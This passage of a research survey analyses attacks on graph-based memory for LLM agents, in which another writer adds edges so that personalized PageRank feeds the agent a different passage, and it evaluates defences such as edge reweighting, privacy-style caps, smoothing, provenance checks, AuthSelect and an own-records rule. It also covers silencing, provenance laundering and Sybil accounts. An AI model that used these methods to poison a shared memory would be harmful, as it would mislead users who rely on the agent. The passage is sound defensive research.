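HippoRAG 2 already has a setting that could make the ranking less sensitive, the factor of 0.05 by which it multiplies passage weights. But the system gives restart weight to every passage in the store, so raising the factor does little for any one of them. With 11,656 passages of average weight 0.001 and three phrase seeds of weight 1, a tenfold increase would raise the best-matching passage's share of restarts only from about 0.3% to 0.4%. The phrase seeds' share would fall from about 20% to 2.5%. New edges at the seeds would then divert less weight, but the correct edges there would also carry less. Giving restart weight only to the few best-matching passages would probably protect those passages more.

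### Edge weights that depend on the question

Another approach is to reduce the weight of edges that have little to do with the question. Lau, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Static Graph*, describe CatRAG, an extension of HippoRAG 2 that does this with a language model. For each question, it takes up to five seed entities and up to 15 relations from each. The model scores each neighbouring entity from 0 to 10 for its usefulness in answering the question, and the program multiplies the edge's stored weight accordingly:

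| Model's score | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0 |
| 4–6 | 0.2–0.3 |
| 7–9 | 2–3 |
| 10 | 5 |

A new edge to an irrelevant entity could therefore lose all its weight before the walk starts, so the walk would never follow it. But the model rates an edge using the stored triple and facts about the neighbour. Errors in either can make the rating wrong, and a wrong rating can multiply a bad edge's weight by five.

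The model scores only edges between entities. For edges from a seed to a passage, CatRAG simply multiplies the weight by 3.5 if the passage supports one of the triples that survived HippoRAG 2's filter. If this rule applied only to the edge between s and A, A would stay ahead of B by 2.6 to 1 after the edit. If it also applied to the new edge, B would still overtake A.

Lau and colleagues measured CatRAG's accuracy on MuSiQue, where its recall@5 was 64.9, compared with 61.4 for HippoRAG 2 using the same models. Without the model's edge scores, CatRAG's recall fell to 63.2. In a sample of 100 questions, the most strongly connected 1% of nodes held 42.5% of the mass, down from 45.7%. These gains require extra model calls for every question, and any variation in the model's scores between runs could change the ranking by itself.

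MemORAI reweights edges with less computation, by comparing embeddings. Pham and colleagues found that this raised recall@10 for conversation turns by 1.9 points on LongMemEval-S and 2.7 points on LoCoMo, compared with equal weights. It doesn't fully protect against edits, because the weight of an edge from an entity to a turn depends on the entity's description and not on the turn. All the turns attached to one entity therefore get equal weights, including newly attached ones. In the example, the edges from s to A and from s to B would have the same weight, so the reweighting alone would not keep A first.

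### Hub penalties

Some systems penalise well-connected nodes, which receive a lot of mass. *Geometric Gain Graph* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) connects passages directly, without entities. If θ is the angle between two passages' embeddings, the edge between them has weight cos θ · sin θ, which favours passages that are related but not near-duplicates. The system then multiplies the weight of each edge into a passage by exp(−βρ), where ρ is that passage's average similarity to the whole collection and β sets the strength of the penalty.

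Removing the penalty lowered answer F1 by 0.9 points on average and by 1.6 points on MuSiQue. The penalty would do little against edits, because ρ depends on a passage's text and doesn't change when the passage gains edges. At the strongest setting in the main tests, β = 0.7, it can at most halve an edge's weight. Other parts of the design offer some protection. The program calculates every edge from embeddings, so a writer can't add one without adding text. It also spreads mass for a single step instead of running PageRank, so only edges that leave a seed have any effect, though they keep their full effect.

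A penalty based on a node's strength would change when edges are added. If we divide each passage's score by its strength in the four-node example, A gets 0.103 and B gets 0.069 after the edit, so A stays first. A also stays first for any weight of the new edge and any α between 0 and 1. But the penalty also lowers the scores of passages that name many entities. If A named nine other entities as well as s, B would rank first even before the edit.

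Leaving hubs out of the graph can make the remaining nodes easier to influence. In an entity graph of the LoCoMo conversations, Paul and colleagues found speakers linked to as many as 336 nodes, while no topic in GAAMA had more than 28 links. If all edges have equal weight, a new edge takes about 0.3% of the mass leaving a speaker with 336 links, but more than 3% of the mass leaving any GAAMA topic.

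### Removing edges before the walk

CatRAG can remove an edge by multiplying its weight by 0, but it needs a language model to decide when to do so. *ISO-RAG* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead filters using the shape of the graph. It starts from a graph of passages and uses a trained embedding to compute a volume for each passage, which is larger for specific passages than for general ones.

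1. For each passage, add up the volumes of the passage and its direct neighbours.
2. Add up the volumes of the passages exactly two steps away.
3. Divide the second total by the first. General passages that connect to many unrelated ones tend to get a high ratio.
4. Remove an edge if the smaller ratio at its two ends is less than β times the larger one. (This β is a different setting from the one in the hub penalty.)

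When Zhang and colleagues tested the filter for accuracy at β = 0.4, it removed 32% of the edges, and recall on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 87.3%, compared with about 71–72% without filtering. The program can compute the ratios in advance, so the filter adds little delay to a search.

An edit can change the ratios as well as the edges. In the four-node example, with a volume of 1 for every node, the seed s has a ratio of 1/3 and A has 1/2, so the filter keeps the edge between them. Adding an edge between s and B puts every node within one step of s. The ratio of s then drops to 0, and the filter removes all of its edges, including the one to A. A graph this small exaggerates the effect, but it shows that adding one edge can cause the filter to remove older ones. An operator could avoid this by keeping the ratios from before the edit, but then the new edge would also pass the filter and B would overtake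 A.

### Blending in text similarity

GAAMA caps the walk bonus at 0.1, which limits how far an edit can move the final score. The program gives the full 0.1 to the node with the highest walk score and scales the others in proportion. In the example, the edit lowers A's bonus from 0.025 to 0.017 and raises B's from 0.007 to 0.022. B can overtake A only if A's lead in text similarity is less than about 0.006, assuming the program assigns both passages equal confidence.

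Limiting the walk this much also limits what it can contribute. On LoCoMo, GAAMA scored 79.1, compared with 77.8 when Paul and colleagues ranked the same stored records by similarity alone. The difference was larger on questions about time, at 74.3 compared with 71.1. The walk may not account for the whole gain, because the two versions also differed in whether they scaled scores by confidence. These results measure accuracy, not sensitivity to edits, and edges can still bring new candidates into GAAMA's pool.

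### Capping what an edge can carry

Research on privacy offers a more direct way to limit how much one edit changes the ranking. An algorithm is differentially private if its output hardly reveals whether any one item was in the data. In a social network, that item might be an edge representing a friendship between two users. To hide the edge, the algorithm must give nearly the same output with and without it, which is also what an operator of a graph memory wants. *Differentially Private Graph Learning via Sensitivity-Bounded Personalized PageRank* (Epasto, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2022) presents a version of PageRank with this property.

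Their method treats walk mass as a flow that starts at the seed. In each round, a node adds a share α of the flow it processes to its own score and sends the rest along its edges in equal parts. Their walkers sometimes stay where they are for a step, which slightly changes the meaning of α. Because a new edge matters most at a node with few edges, the capped version limits the total flow a node may process to T times its number of edges. Any flow above the limit goes unused.

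The operator chooses σ, the largest total change in scores that one edge may cause, and the program sets T to about σ/(3−α). The proof bounds the difference between the scores with and without the edge. The cap limits how much the two nodes at the ends of the edge can add to this difference in each round. What is left from earlier rounds is multiplied by at most 1−α each round, so the sum over all rounds is at most σ.

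The loss of accuracy depends on how many edges the nodes have. In the HotpotQA question discussed earlier, the boundary gap was 0.00076, so σ must be below that to rule out a flip. At a setting equivalent to α = 0.5, the theorem then guarantees the same scores as the uncapped method only if every node has at least about 10,500 edges, but the median node strength in one of the MuSiQue graphs was 4. Epasto and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this trade-off. When every node has at least D edges, one edge can change the true scores by an amount proportional to 1/D, so a method much less sensitive than that can't approximate them well on all such graphs.

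Below that number of edges, the cap shrinks the score gaps between passages as well as the changes. In the four-node example with σ = 0.1, the scores are as follows.

| Passage | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| B | 0.0018 | 0.0083 |

The total change is about 0.02, well within the limit, but B still overtakes A. The cap has removed the drain, because the seed may process more flow once it has a third edge, so A loses nothing. The remaining capture is enough for B to overtake A at every σ between 0 and 1. In a larger graph where many nodes reach their caps, a passage's score would depend mostly on how many edges it has from those nodes, which new edges directly increase.

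The paper's experiments used a variant that leaves the seed's own edges uncapped and excludes them from the guarantee. This makes sense for a social network, where the seed is the user who sees the results and already knows their own friends. The variant would be a poor fit for a graph memory, because edits at the seeds have the largest effects. The experiments used seeds with at least 50 edges and measured how well the method preserved the ranking after noise was added for privacy. They did not involve passage retrieval.

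### Protecting a few chosen edges

An operator can also keep the ranking method unchanged and protect parts of the graph from edits. In *Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness on Graphs*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2021) look for the pairs of nodes most worth protecting. Edits can't add or remove an edge between the nodes in a protected pair. The method first finds the worst permitted edits, using Bojchevski and Günnemann's search. It then estimates how much protecting each pair would improve the worst-case result, protects the best pair, and repeats until it reaches the limit on protected pairs.

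When edits could only delete edges, protecting 5% of the edges raised the share of certifiably robust nodes by 12%, 42% and 65% on three graphs. Additions were harder to defend against. On the Cora-ML citation graph, the certified share rose from 13% to 26%, but this required protecting 1% of all node pairs, or about 79,000 pairs in a graph with only 7,981 edges.

Tao and colleagues also tried a separate attack that could change up to 20% of the edges. It reduced classification accuracy on Cora-ML from 83.7% to 77.5%, but only to 81.5% when 5% of the edges were protected. Protection had no effect on accuracy in the unedited graph because it changes neither the edges nor the classifier. The protected pairs were often edges that lie on many shortest paths, which suggests that in a memory, protection would favour bridges between documents.

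In the four-node example, no single edit from the earlier table changes the top passage if nobody can delete the edge between s and A or add one between s and B. A real memory is harder to protect this way, mainly because so many edges could be added. A question with five seeds and 11,656 passages has 58,280 seed-passage pairs, and other questions have other seeds. Blocking additions also keeps out edges that are true.

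The method doesn't yet scale to such graphs either. It needs memory proportional to the square of the number of nodes, and the largest graph in the tests had 3,069 nodes. For the HotpotQA graph with 104,480 nodes, a single table of all node pairs would take about 44 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

### Averaging over thinned graphs

Randomised smoothing runs the same ranking on many altered copies of the graph. The program might make 100 copies and drop each edge from each copy with probability q. It then selects the passages that reach the top k most often. A new edge is missing from about a fraction q of the copies, so it can't affect the results there.

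This doesn't keep A first in the example, because the old edges are dropped as often as the new one. A copy with only the edge from s to A is as likely as a copy with only the edge from s to B. When both edges remain, B ranks ahead of A if the edge between e and B also remains, and ties with A otherwise. B therefore ranks first in more copies than A does at every q between 0 and 1.

Removing random edges may reduce accuracy only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues gave ISO-RAG's filter random scores, recall was about the same as with no filter. But recall was also only about two points higher than with plain embedding search, so the unfiltered graph added little that random removal could destroy. They tested one thinned graph rather than an average over many. Averaging also takes longer. Pham and colleagues report 12.4 milliseconds for one walk on LoCoMo, so 100 walks in sequence would take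 about 1.2 seconds per question.

Smoothing can guarantee that a passage stays ahead of a rival if its lead is wide enough. If each copy drops each edge independently with probability q, then m added edges are all missing from a share q^m of the copies, and those copies look just like thinned copies of the original graph. In the worst case, the added edges decide the result in every other copy. The guarantee then holds only if q^m is more than 1/2, even when the passage was in the top k in every original copy and the rival was in none. For six added edges, q must be above 0.89. A path of two edges would then survive in only about 1% of the copies, so the memory would lose almost all of its multi-hop retrieval.

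## Deciding whose edges count

The remedies so far work the same way regardless of who added an edge. In a shared memory, some edges come from the person asking the question and others from a colleague, a tool or a crawled web page. If the operator records where each edge came from, the ranking can treat edges differently depending on their source.

Suppose that in the four-node example, Ana wrote passages A and B, and all three original edges came from her text. Ben, who uses the same memory, adds the edge between the seed s and B. When Ana asks her question, the agent now reads B instead of A.

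### What a check on passages misses

Many defences for agent memory check the origin of each record the agent retrieves. B passes any such check, because Ana wrote it and nobody has changed it. The agent is reading B only because of Ben's edge, but that edge isn't in the prompt, so a check on the prompt can't detect it.

In June 2026, Fei and colleagues tested several of these defences on 615 trials in which the agent had answered correctly before someone added edges. With no defence, 5.4% of the answers went wrong. Scoring each record's trustworthiness left that rate unchanged, as did looking for disagreement among the retrieved records. Re-ranking the records by origin raised it to 7.8%. For the latest version of their paper, they ran the original code of A-MemGuard, a published defence that looks for disagreement, on 42 sets of passages that had led to wrong answers. It prevented none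 of the errors, and on the unedited versions of those 42 cases it spoiled nine correct answers by discarding the gold passage as an outlier.

A filter that runs after ranking can remove a passage from the five selected, but it can't bring back one that fell to sixth place. Recovering that passage requires ranking again from the graph.

Keeping a fuller history of each record doesn't help by itself. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a memory in which every entry carries a signed note of its writer, its trust level and its parent entries. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, trace a record's ancestors and lower its score if any of them is untrusted. But Ben's edge is not an ancestor of B, which Ana wrote before the edge existed, so B has no untrusted ancestors. MAP-Graph ranks by text similarity multiplied by trust, so an edge like Ben's wouldn't affect its ranking. A memory that ranked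 by PageRank and relied on the same check would miss the edge.

### Refusing or discounting other people's additions

Ana's memory could reject everything Ben writes. Fei and colleagues tested this on 694 questions from the LoCoMo conversations, treating one speaker as the user and the other as an outside writer. Recall@5 fell by nearly half, because the evidence was often something the other speaker had said.

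A milder version keeps Ben's passages but removes all his edges. A search can still find his passages by their wording, but a graph walk from Ana's entities can't reach them, so they no longer contribute multi-hop evidence. In the Graphiti test with community summaries, removing the other speaker's edges lowered accuracy from 10.7% to 8.2%, and refusing the additions entirely lowered it to 8.0%.

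Another option is to leave the graph alone and drop any selected passage close to a suspect edge. Dropping passages within two edges removed almost every needed passage in the LoCoMo test. Two passages that name the same entity are two edges apart, so nearly everything one speaker says is within two edges of something the other says. In the Graphiti test, facts from the outside speaker touched the needed entity in 95% of cases.

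The ranking could also give untrusted records a lower score instead of excluding them. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tried this in a memory without a graph, where a record's score was a weighted sum of similarity and trust. An untrusted record outranks a trusted one if its lead in similarity is greater than

w_t · (difference in trust) / w_s

where w_t and w_s are the weights on trust and similarity. With the system's default weights, the required lead was 0.175. False records phrased like the question had a lead of 0.32 over the genuine evidence, so the penalty made no measurable difference. Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust until the required lead was 0.544, which shut out untrusted records completely. When the evidence itself carried the untrusted label, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, although that store contained no false records. Karunanidhi suggests limiting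 how much of the prompt untrusted records may fill, but has not tested it.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in *SAFE-Mem* when they tested TMA-NM, the strict origin-based defence in Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026). When users had asked an agent to remember something, it later gave the right content 72% to 80% of the time without a defence, depending on the model, and 2% to 10% of the time with TMA-NM. Louck's tests showed no such loss, but independent sources had confirmed the legitimate actions in them.

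SAFE-Mem labels each claim with the uses its source can support. For example, a web page's statement that a product has approval can appear in a report about the page, but the agent can't treat it as the user's own policy. With these labels, the agent gave the right content 83% to 86% of the time. The system ranks the permitted claims by similarity, so it doesn't have to decide which edges a walk may follow.

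### Caps and trusted starting points

A share cap limits any one writer's influence, for instance by limiting the share of a node's strength that can come from that writer's edges. In the example, Ben's edge makes up a third of the seed's new strength. A cap of one half would leave the edge unchanged, and B would still overtake A. A cap of one quarter at the seed would reduce the edge's weight to 0.67, just under the 0.68 needed for B to overtake A. The right cap therefore depends on the gap, which differs from question to question.

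TrustRank, a 2004 method for fighting web spam, spreads trust outwards from a set of pages that people have checked. In a graph memory, the walk could similarly restart at records from trusted writers. Farach-Colton and colleagues give a theoretical reason to use a trusted set. Suppose a spammer who can create pages for free copies the entire web. Without a trusted set, a ranking has no basis for placing the original higher, so the spammer's copy might get at least half the total score. If the walk restarts at a trusted page instead, the spammer has to acquire pages that already rank well.

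That result assumes that spammers can change only the links on their own pages. But Ben can attach an edge to s, so a walk that starts from a trusted place can still follow that edge. A graph memory also uses the restarts to take the question into account, so moving them to trusted records makes the ranking less relevant to what Ana asked.

### Running the selection again

In June 2026, Fei and colleagues proposed a defence called AuthSelect, which compares the agent's result with the one it would get without the suspect edges.

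1. Rank the passages on the full graph and produce an answer.
2. Remove every edge whose writer lacks authority, whatever nodes it connects.
3. Run the same ranking again and produce an answer from its top k.
4. If the answers agree, return the first. If they differ, return the second, or ask a person when the action has serious consequences.

Step 2 is based on who wrote the edge because the nodes it connects can be misleading. Ben's edge connects an entity in Ana's text to a passage Ana wrote, so checking those two nodes would reveal nothing wrong.

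The second walk took 0.038 to 0.052 seconds, or about 2% to 3% of the total time per question. The agent needs to call the answering model again only if the selection changes.

AuthSelect prevented all the misdirected transfers in the June tests. This result was almost guaranteed, because the tests counted only tasks the agent had done correctly before the edit, and removing the added edges restores the original graph. AuthSelect also blocked no correct answers on unedited graphs, but those graphs contained no unauthenticated edges to remove.

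The tests with incomplete records better show how AuthSelect would work in practice. With no defence, 4.8% of answers to 228 HotpotQA questions went wrong. This fell to 3.5% when AuthSelect could identify only 60% of the added edges, and to 1.6% when it could identify 95%. Partial records therefore help, but even a few unidentified edges can still cause wrong answers.

Edges from other people are harder to handle when they are useful. In a test with nine cases where unauthenticated edges helped, removing all such edges eliminated the benefit. Allowing them in low-risk answers but requiring authenticated edges for consequential actions preserved the benefit and still blocked the harmful edits. Nine cases are too few to show how often an operator would have to choose between keeping the benefit and blocking harmful edits.

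### The own-records rule

The latest version of the paper proposes a narrower restriction, the own-records rule. Each record belongs to the writer who added it. Entities belong to nobody, since several people's records may name them. When Ana asks a question, the walk uses

- every edge that Ana wrote, and
- an edge from another writer only if at least one of its ends is a record that writer owns.

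Ben's edge from s to B fails this test because s is an entity and B belongs to Ana. The walk skips that edge, so the scores stay at 7/45 for A and 2/45 for B, and the agent reads A.

If Ben had written passage B, the edge would count. B would overtake A, 4/29 to 3/29, and the agent would read B. Checking the origin of passages would then work, because the passage that gained from the edge would be traceable to Ben.

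Ben can also write a new passage, C, that names both s and the entity e. The edges from C to these two entities count, so walkers can go from s through C to e and on to Ana's passage B. C then scores 0.125, A 0.101 and B 0.024. C ranks first because the walkers Ben redirects have to pass through it. If the program also extracts a triple from C that links s to e, the weight the triple adds to the existing edge does not count, because neither end is Ben's record.

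### How much one writer can change

Let X be the set of Ben's records, π(X) the mass they held before his additions and π′(X) the mass they hold afterwards. Under the own-records rule,

total change in scores ≤ (2/α) · [π(X) + π′(X)]

We can prove the bound by comparing two walkers, one on the graph without Ben's additions and one on the graph with them. They restart together and make the same choices whenever they can. At a node Ben doesn't own, his additions can change the chance of stepping onto one of his records, but not the relative chances of stepping to the other neighbours. The walkers can therefore stay together until at least one of them lands on a record of Ben's, and the next restart brings them back together. Each separation lasts 1/α steps on average, so they are apart for at most a fraction [π(X) + π′(X)]/α of the time. The total change includes both losses and gains, so it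 is at most twice this.

The bound has the same factor, 2/α, as Ng, Zheng and Jordan's, but it depends on the mass of Ben's records instead of the mass of all the nodes he touches, which could include the seed. For passage C, the bound is 4 · 0.125 = 0.5 and the actual total change is 0.25.

The proof assumes that the records of who wrote each edge are correct, and that everyone else's edges and the restart probability stay the same. It also assumes that Ben's additions don't change where restarts land, except by sending some of them to his own records. This last assumption fails in HippoRAG 2, where Ben's passages can change both the seeds and their restart weights. The total change in restart weights must then be added to the bound.

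For the HotpotQA question with a gap of 0.00076, the bound rules out a flip only if the shares of the mass held by Ben's records before and after the edit add up to less than 0.00019. Fei and colleagues tested additions designed with the rule in mind, using up to 80 records from one writer. The scores changed by about 5% of the bound in the median case and never by more than about 10%.

### What each remedy costs

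The table gives recall@5 on LoCoMo before any harmful edit, so the differences show how much each remedy lowers recall in normal use. Fei and colleagues measured the cap and the TrustRank-style restarts on a slightly smaller set of 665 questions, where the own-records rule also scored 0.396.

| Remedy | Recall@5 on the clean graph |
|---|---|
| None | 0.395 |
| Own-records rule | 0.396 |
| Cap of one half on a writer's share | 0.375 |
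| Refusing other writers' additions | 0.215 |
| TrustRank-style restarts | 0.212 |
| Dropping passages within two edges | 0.001 |

The own-records rule did not measurably worsen retrieval. Most of what one speaker needed from the other was evidently in the other speaker's own passages, which reached the top five even without the edges that speaker's text had added between entities. The result was the same when the researchers divided the memory among four or six parties instead of two.

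The rule also protected the gold passages best. Under each of six kinds of harmful edit, it kept at least one gold passage in the top five on 58.8% of questions, because the walk ignored the added edges. The share cap did so on 50.5% to 57.7% of questions, and the TrustRank-style restarts on 25.4% to 31.3%. The restarts scored low mainly because they had already lost many gold passages on the clean graph.

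In Graphiti, the rule did make the agent see the needed entity's community less often, on 71.0% of questions instead of 84.5%. This is probably because Graphiti's edges connect entities, which nobody owns, so the clustering can't use any of the other speaker's edges. But with the rule, this stayed at 71.0% after the edits that had cut the undefended memory's figure to just over half. Answer accuracy on the clean graph was 9.6% with the rule, about a percentage point lower than without it, which could be chance.

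Running the walk on a filtered graph should take no longer than AuthSelect's extra walk, and it replaces the normal walk instead of adding another. The larger burden is in storage and design, because the memory has to store who wrote every edge and every record.

### What a writer can still do

Under the own-records rule, Ben's records can still draw mass away from Ana's seeds. This can't reorder Ana's passages if the question has only one seed, no passage has restart weight, and Ben's record connects only to that seed. Her passages then get all their mass from the seed, so each loses the same fraction. Ben's record may take a place in the top five, but anyone inspecting the prompt would see it.

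When a query has several seeds, passages that depend on the affected seed lose more mass than the others, and a needed passage can drop out of the results. Fei and colleagues call this silencing. An operator can use the drain formula and the seed's original strength to calculate beforehand how much added weight would cause silencing. The operator can also easily compute the extreme case by running the walk as if no mass could pass from the seeds to other people's records. In that case, silencing affects 9.7% of queries.

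Realistic numbers of records had much less effect. In the tests with up to 80 records, there were at most 0.3% of questions where the gold passage dropped out and none of the writer's records appeared in the top five. Including cases where one of those records did appear, the gold passage dropped out on 1.5% to 6.1% of questions. An operator could catch many of the cases where a record appeared by checking who wrote the selected passages, a kind of check that failed against edges alone.

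### Finding out who wrote an edge

All of this depends on correct labels, which current memories often lack. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, says that the tracking of where memories come from is underdeveloped. It recommends storing each item's source, time of writing, later updates and any event that invalidates it. A graph memory would have to store the same information for its edges as well as its records.

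Some edges have no single writer. If Ana's text and Ben's text both support a relation, the graph may store one edge of weight 2. Removing Ben's influence means subtracting 1, which is possible only if the memory stores the two contributions separately. Synonym edges are more difficult because the program creates them itself, and a link between a name in Ana's text and a similar name in Ben's depends on both texts. SAFE-Mem gives a claim the lowest authority of any text in the model's input when it extracted the claim. A graph memory could label synonym edges the same way, but it would then lose some correct links between Ana's and Ben's names for the same thing.

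Summarising a text can erase the record of where it came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that read untrusted pages and then store a short note in their own words. If the memory lists the agent as the writer, every edge extracted from the note looks trustworthy. Louck tested defences against this and two related problems. One defence, which followed links between derived records, still allowed 47% of the harmful actions. TMA-NM allowed none, because it permanently sets the origin when the text is written and passes the lowest trust level on to anything derived from it.

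An agent asked to cite its sources may list only some of the sources behind a memory, as *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out, so its citations aren't enough to decide ownership. A note that drew on both Ana and Ben but cited only Ana would get the wrong owner, and its edges would pass the own-records rule. Louck's guarantee also assumes that the label is right when the record first arrives, and it doesn't cover memory shared between agents.

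A correct label also doesn't show that a statement is true or still applies. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a genuine booking confirmation, which can still be traced to its source after someone cancels the booking. Marking such a fact as withdrawn may not stop the agent from retrieving it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems and found that none reliably kept revoked facts out of retrieval. In a graph memory, the edges that came from a withdrawn source also need removing, or they will keep directing the walk after the source's text is gone.

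### One party with many identities

In a Sybil attack, one person opens many accounts to get around limits that apply to each writer separately. Under a share cap, for example, ten accounts get ten shares. The own-records bound is more robust because its proof still works when X stands for the records of all ten accounts together. Extra accounts therefore raise the limit only if they let the attacker add more records.

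According to *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017), many defences against Sybil attacks in social networks assume that fake accounts can easily connect to one another but rarely to honest users. If so, a random walk from an honest user seldom reaches a fake account. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) describes SybilLimit, which admits a number of fake accounts proportional to log n for each connection they have to an honest user, where n is the size of the network. This guarantee fails if there are too many of these connections.

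Connections between fake and honest users are common from the start in a graph memory, because a new account can create one just by writing a sentence that names one of Ana's entities. *A Random Walk based Trust Ranking in Distributed Systems* (2019) tested a PageRank-style ranking for spotting fake users and concluded that it wasn't resistant to them in practice. The ranking wrongly marked about 30% of honest users as fake, and with a restart probability of 0.1, these errors rose sharply at around five connections between fake and honest users.

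Making accounts harder to obtain works better when existing members have to vouch for new ones. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) studies a system in which each member can issue Δ certifications and a newcomer needs δ of them. The number of fakes within d steps of the attackers is at most

c · (1 + a + a² + … + a^d), with a = Δ − δ + 1

where c is the number of certifications the attackers can issue at the start. If members can issue 10 each and newcomers need 5, attackers with 20 certifications could create at most 860 fakes within two steps. The limit is finite, but it grows quickly with the distance the system allows.

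Endorsements could also let useful edges through. Suppose Ben notices that "CFH" and "CFH Clearing" are the same company and links them. The own-records rule excludes his link, even though it is correct and would help Ana. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory in which an item becomes available to everyone without further checks once enough users have confirmed its exact content. Each identity can endorse an item only once. In a test with up to 90 agents, no directly injected false item reached this status. The paper's guarantees assume a limit on how many identities an adversary can control, because an adversary with enough accounts might supply all the confirmations.

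The same process could apply to an edge, as long as reviewers see both the edge and how it changes the ranking. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in their design, untrusted content can't affect the agent's behaviour unless it changes something on the confirmation display. A graph memory would meet this standard only if unconfirmed edges did not influence which trusted passages the agent reads. Nobody seems to have tested endorsements for edges in a memory that ranks by PageRank.

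### Memories with one writer

Many personal agents have a single user, and the memory may list that user as the writer of everything in it. In that case, the own-records rule removes no edges and AuthSelect leaves none out. If the extraction program misreads one of Ana's own notes and links s to B, no rule about ownership will keep A first.

The operator could label edges more finely by treating each import, tool or version of the extraction program as a separate writer, even though all of them act for Ana. The operator could then run the selection with and without one import's edges to see which questions they affect. If the results differ, the operator would know which edges to read first, though a difference wouldn't prove that the import was wrong, since correct new information should also change some results.
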